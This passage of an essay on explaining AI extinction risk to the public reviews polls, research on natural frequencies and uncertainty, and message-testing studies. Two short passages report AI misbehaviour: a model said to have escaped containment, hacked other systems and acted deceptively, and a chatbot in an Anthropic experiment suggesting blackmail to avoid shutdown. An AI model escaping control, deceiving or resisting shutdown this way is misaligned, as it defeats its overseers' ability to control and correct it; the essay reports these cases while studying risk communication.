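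Respondents may also write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than the usual ones. A similar drop would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million, and a reply to Pascal's mugging that relied on the survey would fail. Grace doubts that this happened in her surveys, because someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the question also give similar or somewhat higher numbers. She is probably right, but asking AI researchers the question in both forms would test this.

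Even if the 10% estimate is sincere, the plane differs from AI in ways that matter to the decision. Aircraft engineers have crash records and can test a wing until it breaks, so their warning would be much better evidence than one from AI researchers. A passenger can also usually stay at home without losing much. But if she would die without treatment at a hospital she could reach only by air, she should board despite the 10% risk. People who expect AI to cure diseases may see everyone's position as closer to hers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that, on average, the researchers in 2022 gave a 24% chance to an extremely good long-run outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one.

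But few patients would have to choose between flying immediately and never flying. If half the engineers were worried, a patient who could survive the delay would want them to fix the plane first. With AI, a few companies decide when to go ahead for everyone, including people who would rather not take the risk.

The comparison corrects the inference the brother made when he first heard the 10% figure, because he wouldn't call a plane safe if it had a 10% chance of crashing, even though it would probably land safely. The comparison doesn't give him any reason to believe the figure itself.

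### Why so many people say extinction is likely and do so little

Polls seem to show that many Americans are more worried than the researchers. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely" (53% together, after rounding). If these people meant a probability above one half, their p(doom) is more than five times Hubinger's stated minimum.

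Very few people who think AI could end humanity act as if they believed it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only 2% did both. About 300 people came to a London protest in February 2026 that campaigners called the largest ever on AI safety, according to SmarterArticles.

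One explanation is that the answers are not credences. The Yahoo/YouGov question had no "not sure" option, although many others in the same survey did, so people with no opinion had to pick a side or skip it. Respondents' other answers are also hard to reconcile with a settled view. For example, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people couldn't control it, so at least 24% thought both likely. And 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity but didn't expect its effect to be mostly negative.

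Answers to questions about concern are also hard to interpret. In 2023, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but more were concerned when the question named AI or certain other causes. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy. That label may be too harsh, because people can take "how concerned are you?" to be asking how likely the event is or how bad it would be, and the conjunction rule applies only to likelihood. People also express concern readily. In another YouGov poll, 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, and 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation.

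Another explanation is that many people believe the danger is real but see nothing useful to do about it. Under the rule, the case for an action depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and one more person at a march reduces it very little. Someone with a p(doom) of 50% could therefore stay at home without inconsistency, and could also use a chatbot to write emails, since giving it up would protect nobody. The prediction in the Yahoo/YouGov survey also had no deadline, so a person who expects the end in 500 years can agree with it and still vote based on grocery prices.

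If this is right, people should be readier to support a precaution when someone else would carry it out, and there is some evidence that they are. SmarterArticles describes a POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults, taken a few days after Hubinger's post, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Asked about development, 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that work on it should be paused, while 31% wanted it to continue. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a pause, and they may want one because they worry about jobs or misinformation. To test whether people apply the expected-value rule, a pollster could ask each person how likely AI is to destroy humanity and by when, and then how many years they would wait for a new cancer drug if waiting cut that probability in half.

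## What helps non-specialists follow the argument

Few people who call extinction likely do anything about it, and the researcher's brother doesn't even call it likely. The researcher could try to persuade him in three ways. She could teach him the norm by explaining why a precaution can be worth taking against something that probably won't happen. She could restate her point in a form he can grasp intuitively, as the comparison with a plane does. Or she could argue without the norm, for example by saying that nobody should build a machine they can't switch off, which he can accept without multiplying the probability of a harm by its size.

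The best way to explain AI risk to non-specialists depends on whether the aim is for them to understand the argument, agree with it or act on it. A message that serves one of these aims can harm another. Someone told only that the people building AI fear it could kill everyone might write to their member of parliament with no idea of the reasons for that fear. Going through Carlsmith's six premises might help the same person understand the argument for the first time, but they might then reject it at the third premise.

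### Counting people instead of multiplying probabilities

Most psychological research on restating norms uses problems like the medical test. Instead of giving percentages, psychologists can say that of 98 people who test positive, 9 are ill. These figures are natural frequencies, or counts of how many people in a group are ill, test positive, or both. In 2017, McDowell and Jacobs combined the results of many experiments and found that, on average, 4% of people solved these problems when the figures were probabilities and 24% when they were natural frequencies.

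*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) illustrates the difference between probabilities and natural frequencies with a problem about heroin. Readers have to work out how likely it is that someone with fresh needle marks is addicted. In the first version, 0.01% of people are addicted and all of them have needle marks, as do 0.19% of everyone else. In the second, 10 people in 100,000 are addicted and all 10 have needle marks, as do 190 of the other 99,990. Readers of the second version can fairly easily see that 10 of the 200 people with needle marks are addicted, or 5%. The counts already include the base rate, so readers don't have to remember to allow for it.

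Three quarters of people still get such problems wrong when the numbers are given as counts. Weber and colleagues examined people's written working and found that many had turned the counts back into percentages and then failed to reach the answer. They suspect that schooling is partly responsible, because German textbooks mostly use probabilities, increasingly so in the later school years. People who have practised a complicated method often keep using it when an easier one is available. Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 by teaching people an awkward way to measure out water with three jars. Most of them kept using it after it had become unnecessary. Training can therefore make a norm feel familiar and also make it harder to apply.

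Drawing the counts as a tree helps further. The tree splits the whole group into ill and healthy people, then splits each of those groups by test result. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* compares four ways of presenting the same problems.

| | Correct answers | Median time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, as text | 6% | 9 min 59 s |
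| Probabilities, as a tree | 22% | 5 min 47 s |
| Natural frequencies, as text | 42% | 4 min 13 s |
| Natural frequencies, as a tree | 60% | 2 min 55 s |

Trees of counts also seem to be a good way to teach the norm itself. According to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, people taught to draw them were almost three times as accurate two months later as people taught Bayes' rule as a formula. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* reports a smaller gain from brief tutorials, which raised success rates from just under 55% to 70–72%.

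An AI safety researcher could use counts of honest and deceptive models to explain what a clean test result shows. But she can't use counts to explain her estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe, because there is only one world to count. She could say that AI kills everyone in 10 out of 100 worlds like this one, but nobody has observed those worlds, and the phrase would make her guess sound even more as if she had worked it out by a set method.

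Counts would not solve her brother's problem anyway, because they help people work out a probability and he needs help deciding how to act on one.

### Words, numbers and admitted doubt

An expert who distrusts her own probability estimate might prefer to use words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, uses a set of fixed phrases, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. According to Fordham University, the psychologist David Budescu and researchers in 24 countries asked more than 11,000 people what such phrases meant in sentences from the panel's reports. Most put "very likely" at around 70%. People generally placed the phrases closer to 50% than the scientists intended, so "very unlikely" would sound more probable than it should. When the sentences gave the number as well as the phrase, the share of people who correctly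 understood the most extreme phrases doubled.

Putting a number next to a verbal probability helps readers most. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how 924 people interpreted phrases that American intelligence agencies use. When the number followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", people's readings matched the official meaning 66% of the time, compared with 32% when they saw no numbers. Putting the numbers behind a link or in a pop-up box did not help much. An expert who speaks of "a small but serious chance", one of the wordings Valentine considered, should therefore add her figure right after it.

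Many experts worry that people will trust them less if they admit how uncertain a figure is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with short texts on unemployment, tigers in India and global temperature. In the unemployment text, an official report put the number of unemployed people in Britain at 1,484,000. Some people also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 on a seven-point scale when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The small drop with the range could be due to chance.

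van der Bles and colleagues found much the same across four experiments with 4,249 people. Ranges lowered trust in the number slightly, words lowered it more, and ranges hardly affected trust in the people who had produced the number. On the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw different versions of a real article about unemployment. Those who saw a range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure no less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, report similar results from 10,519 people who read COVID-19 statistics.

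People also seem to judge uncertain advice differently from advisers who say they are unsure. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who rated advisers' forecasts or chose between advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability. When choosing between advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

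In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) then tested whether people take such advice when money depends on it. In 12 studies, 17,615 people predicted things like the total score in a football game and then saw someone else's forecast. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people who saw the range were more likely to adopt the forecast, though the difference was not always large enough to rule out chance.

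So non-specialists would probably respond better to "my guess is 10%, and I could defend anything from 2% to 30%" than to "I'm not sure, but maybe 10%". However, the ranges in these experiments came from surveys or past results, and an expert on AI would have to invent hers. Her main doubt is about the evidence behind the number, and van der Bles and colleagues did not test how people react to such doubt.

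If people trusted an expert less after she admitted that her evidence was thin, they would be right to. She should accept that loss of trust if she wants people to understand the danger, but she has a reason to keep quiet about the weak evidence if she mainly wants agreement or wants to reach a large audience. In an analysis of more than two million Twitter posts about scientific findings, people shared the more uncertain ones less often.

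### How far messages about AI change people's minds

Before 2023, few people outside the field had come across the argument that AI could cause extinction. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers, asked people to list three things that could wipe out humanity within a century, more than 90% mentioned neither AI nor robots. In 2023 the group's Alexia Georgiadis tested whether news coverage could change this. She ran ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the article or video, 26% to 64% of participants added AI to their list of threats or moved it up.

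Every participant saw a warning, so there was no comparison group. Someone who has just watched a video about killer AI and then sees the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. The Observatory also wanted the warnings to work. Field's survey did have a comparison group, and it found that warnings were not clearly more persuasive than an ordinary news article about AI, though it had fewer participants and they had technical training.

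Researchers with no campaign to promote also found that reading can change people's views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that models "think", affects readers' opinions of it. They gave 718 Americans several pages on chatbots or recommendation systems, in human-like or neutral wording, and the wording made little or no difference. Another 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risk, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons. They came to see AI's effect on society as worse and had less confidence in safety testing. The likelihood ratio in favour of a real change was over 147,000 for the effect on society and about 37 for safety testing.

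The articles' content therefore seems to have mattered more than whether they made AI sound human. But the result was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about people losing control of AI, which is closer to the argument for extinction. Perhaps the readers became more pessimistic about AI in general without taking in that argument. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about loss of control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

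In March 2026 Nate Soares, one of the argument's best-known proponents, presented it to an audience at Harvard in a 13-minute talk. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180, who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

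The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The table shows how the change varied with how much people had already heard about the arguments, leaving out one person who had heard nothing.

| Had heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
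|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers may have moved most because the arguments were new to them, while everyone else had already taken them into account, which is how conditionalization should work. Or they may have moved most because they were least able to spot a weak step, as Alexander's experience with Velikovsky would suggest. Their confidence in their own estimates also rose more than anyone else's, a large increase after an hour's discussion. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, their audience had chosen to attend, and Soares has a career and a book that depend on the argument. Inviting an equally skilled sceptic would be a useful check. If newcomers then lowered their estimates by 12 points,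 the first result would be better evidence of the speaker's skill than of the danger.

### Fear, hope and present harms

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, used a better design for separating the effect of a message from the effect of answering a survey. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic risk from AI. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

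The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the lead was small enough to be due to chance. Its readers thought regulation was more likely to work, and they found the article more credible than the frightening one.

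This pattern fits the rule for precautions. A frightening article makes the danger seem larger, and a hopeful one makes people think a precaution would reduce it. People need to believe both before they take the precaution. But the study used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may have made the difference. Roniger is wary of drawing firm recommendations from her results and admits she tested too many things without strong hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on existential risk, paid for the study.

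Critics of such messages often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

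Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction seemed to rate the impact of present harms a little lower, but this did not happen in the larger third experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

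These results answer the complaint for ordinary readers. Many critics are more worried about politicians, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money. A minister could care equally about both dangers and still have time for only one bill. Hoes and Gilardi did not study how these people divide their time and money, and a survey of public concern wouldn't settle it.

### Arguments that do without probabilities

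Some campaigners have concluded that they should hardly mention extinction to the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to get them to sign a petition or do something similar. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

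Trippenbach and his colleagues work for organizations that want stricter rules for AI, including rules to prevent catastrophe. They hope to build public pressure over jobs and children and use it to win independent audits, safety tests before release, and other measures that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about things they can't connect with their own lives, but they say they have no direct evidence that any of these tendencies explains how people respond to AI.

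A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will kill everyone. If so, a message about losing one's job is better than one about extinction because it is easier to believe. The result also doesn't conflict with Roniger's, because a message can come last among six themes and still have a large effect compared with reading nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, so they can say which messages people preferred but not whether any would get people to act.

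In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious found a way to make people take AI catastrophe more seriously. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which Americans turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

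For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Engagious's account, a model from OpenAI escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. Catastrophe had seemed like speculation to the first groups but now seemed plausible.

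A Bayesian should also find such an incident more informative than a warning from a chief executive, who may have something to sell. It shows that a system can get out of control, which some listeners doubted. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a system could kill everyone, and people tend to overreact to weak evidence, so some participants may have shifted their views too far. We also can't be sure that the incident caused the shift, because the second script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction and dropped an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber. Engagious doesn't report how many people participated or who paid for the research.

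In the first round, participants supported six policies, such as government tests of AI systems and an emergency off switch, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. This result matters more for the researcher and her brother, because they could disagree about the 10%, and about what follows from it, and still vote for the same law. If she only wants the law, she may not need to convince him of anything about probability.

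ControlAI, a British campaign group, briefs lawmakers directly on AI risk, including the risk of extinction. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, wrote in 2025 that the group had briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies and that very few were up to date on AI and its risks. By the end of that year, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This suggests that politicians will listen to the argument about extinction. But the group was describing its own campaign, and nobody compared the politicians it briefed with similar ones it had not. Some politicians might also have backed the call because they trusted the group or expected voters to approve, without having followed the argument.

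### Persuasion without understanding

The experiments on natural frequencies tested reasoning, because people had to work out the right answer to each problem. The tests of AI messages measured people's opinions, preferences or stated intentions afterwards. Hou and colleagues came closest to checking understanding, since they excluded anyone who got fewer than seven out of nine comprehension questions right, but a person can remember what an article said without being able to judge its argument.

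Researchers could test whether a wording helps people reason by giving them sound and flawed versions of the same argument. The flawed version might add up the chances of five routes to catastrophe that all depend on the same unlikely failure. The sound version should persuade people more, and if both persuade them equally, the wording works for some other reason. Researchers could also change the numbers and see whether people respond. Readers who have understood why a 10% risk of extinction matters should care much less about a risk of one in a billion.

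Likelihood ratios also give a way to judge whether it is fair to choose a wording because it persuades. If a wording would persuade people just as much when the danger was tiny, its effect has a likelihood ratio of 1, and people are persuaded without learning anything about the risk. Natural frequencies do better because the counts are low when the risk is low. The comparison with a plane also does better, because people who would refuse a one-in-ten chance of crashing would accept a chance of one in ten million.

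Frightening language does worse. Sunstein's law students were willing to pay more to remove the same risk of cancer after reading a gruesome description. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* gives an example from AI. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and then it got 10 million views. The word came from a detail in Anthropic's paper, but Spartz chose it to attract viewers, and it would have attracted them regardless of how likely such behaviour was outside the experiment.

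Campaigners can reply that no wording is neutral. The researcher's plain "10%" reassured her brother, and if she had refused to think about how it would sound, it would still have affected him in a way she didn't intend. People also can't weigh an argument they never hear. ControlAI's own videos got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid a popular creator to make got 1.6 million. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs an AI safety research group, told the same meeting of video makers as Spartz that terms like "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. He now tells strangers, "I think we might all die". This is blunt, but he believes it, and they respond by asking him to explain, which gives them a chance to question him.

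The plan to campaign on jobs and children is harder to judge. Parents who sign a petition about chatbots may not know that its organizers are mainly worried about extinction. If the rules would also protect children, and the organizers say openly what else they hope the rules will do, nobody has been tricked. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy for anyone to read. It would be different if campaigners pushed for a rule that did little for children and still promoted it as a way to protect them.

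Some people who want to warn others about AI risk are uneasy about measuring success by how many people they frighten. When the results of Georgiadis's study appeared online, a reader with a similar project wrote that they didn't want their work just to give more people "a new nightmare". Another campaigner replied that people have a right to know, and that nobody he knew wished they had heard about climate change later. The right to know is a reason to tell people about the danger and how uncertain it is, but not to choose whichever version alarms them most. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) discusses communication meant to help people make informed decisions when the science is unsettled, rather than to persuade them.

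A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and knows that this is a guess, has a reason to help people understand her argument, even where fear would win more support. If she is badly wrong, a message that persuades people whether or not it is true will spread her mistake to everyone who hears it. If people can follow her reasoning, they have a chance to find the mistake and tell her.

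She can check whether her brother follows the argument by asking him what he would do if the chance were 1%, or one in a million. If his answer changes with the number, he is following it, even if he thinks her estimate is far too high.
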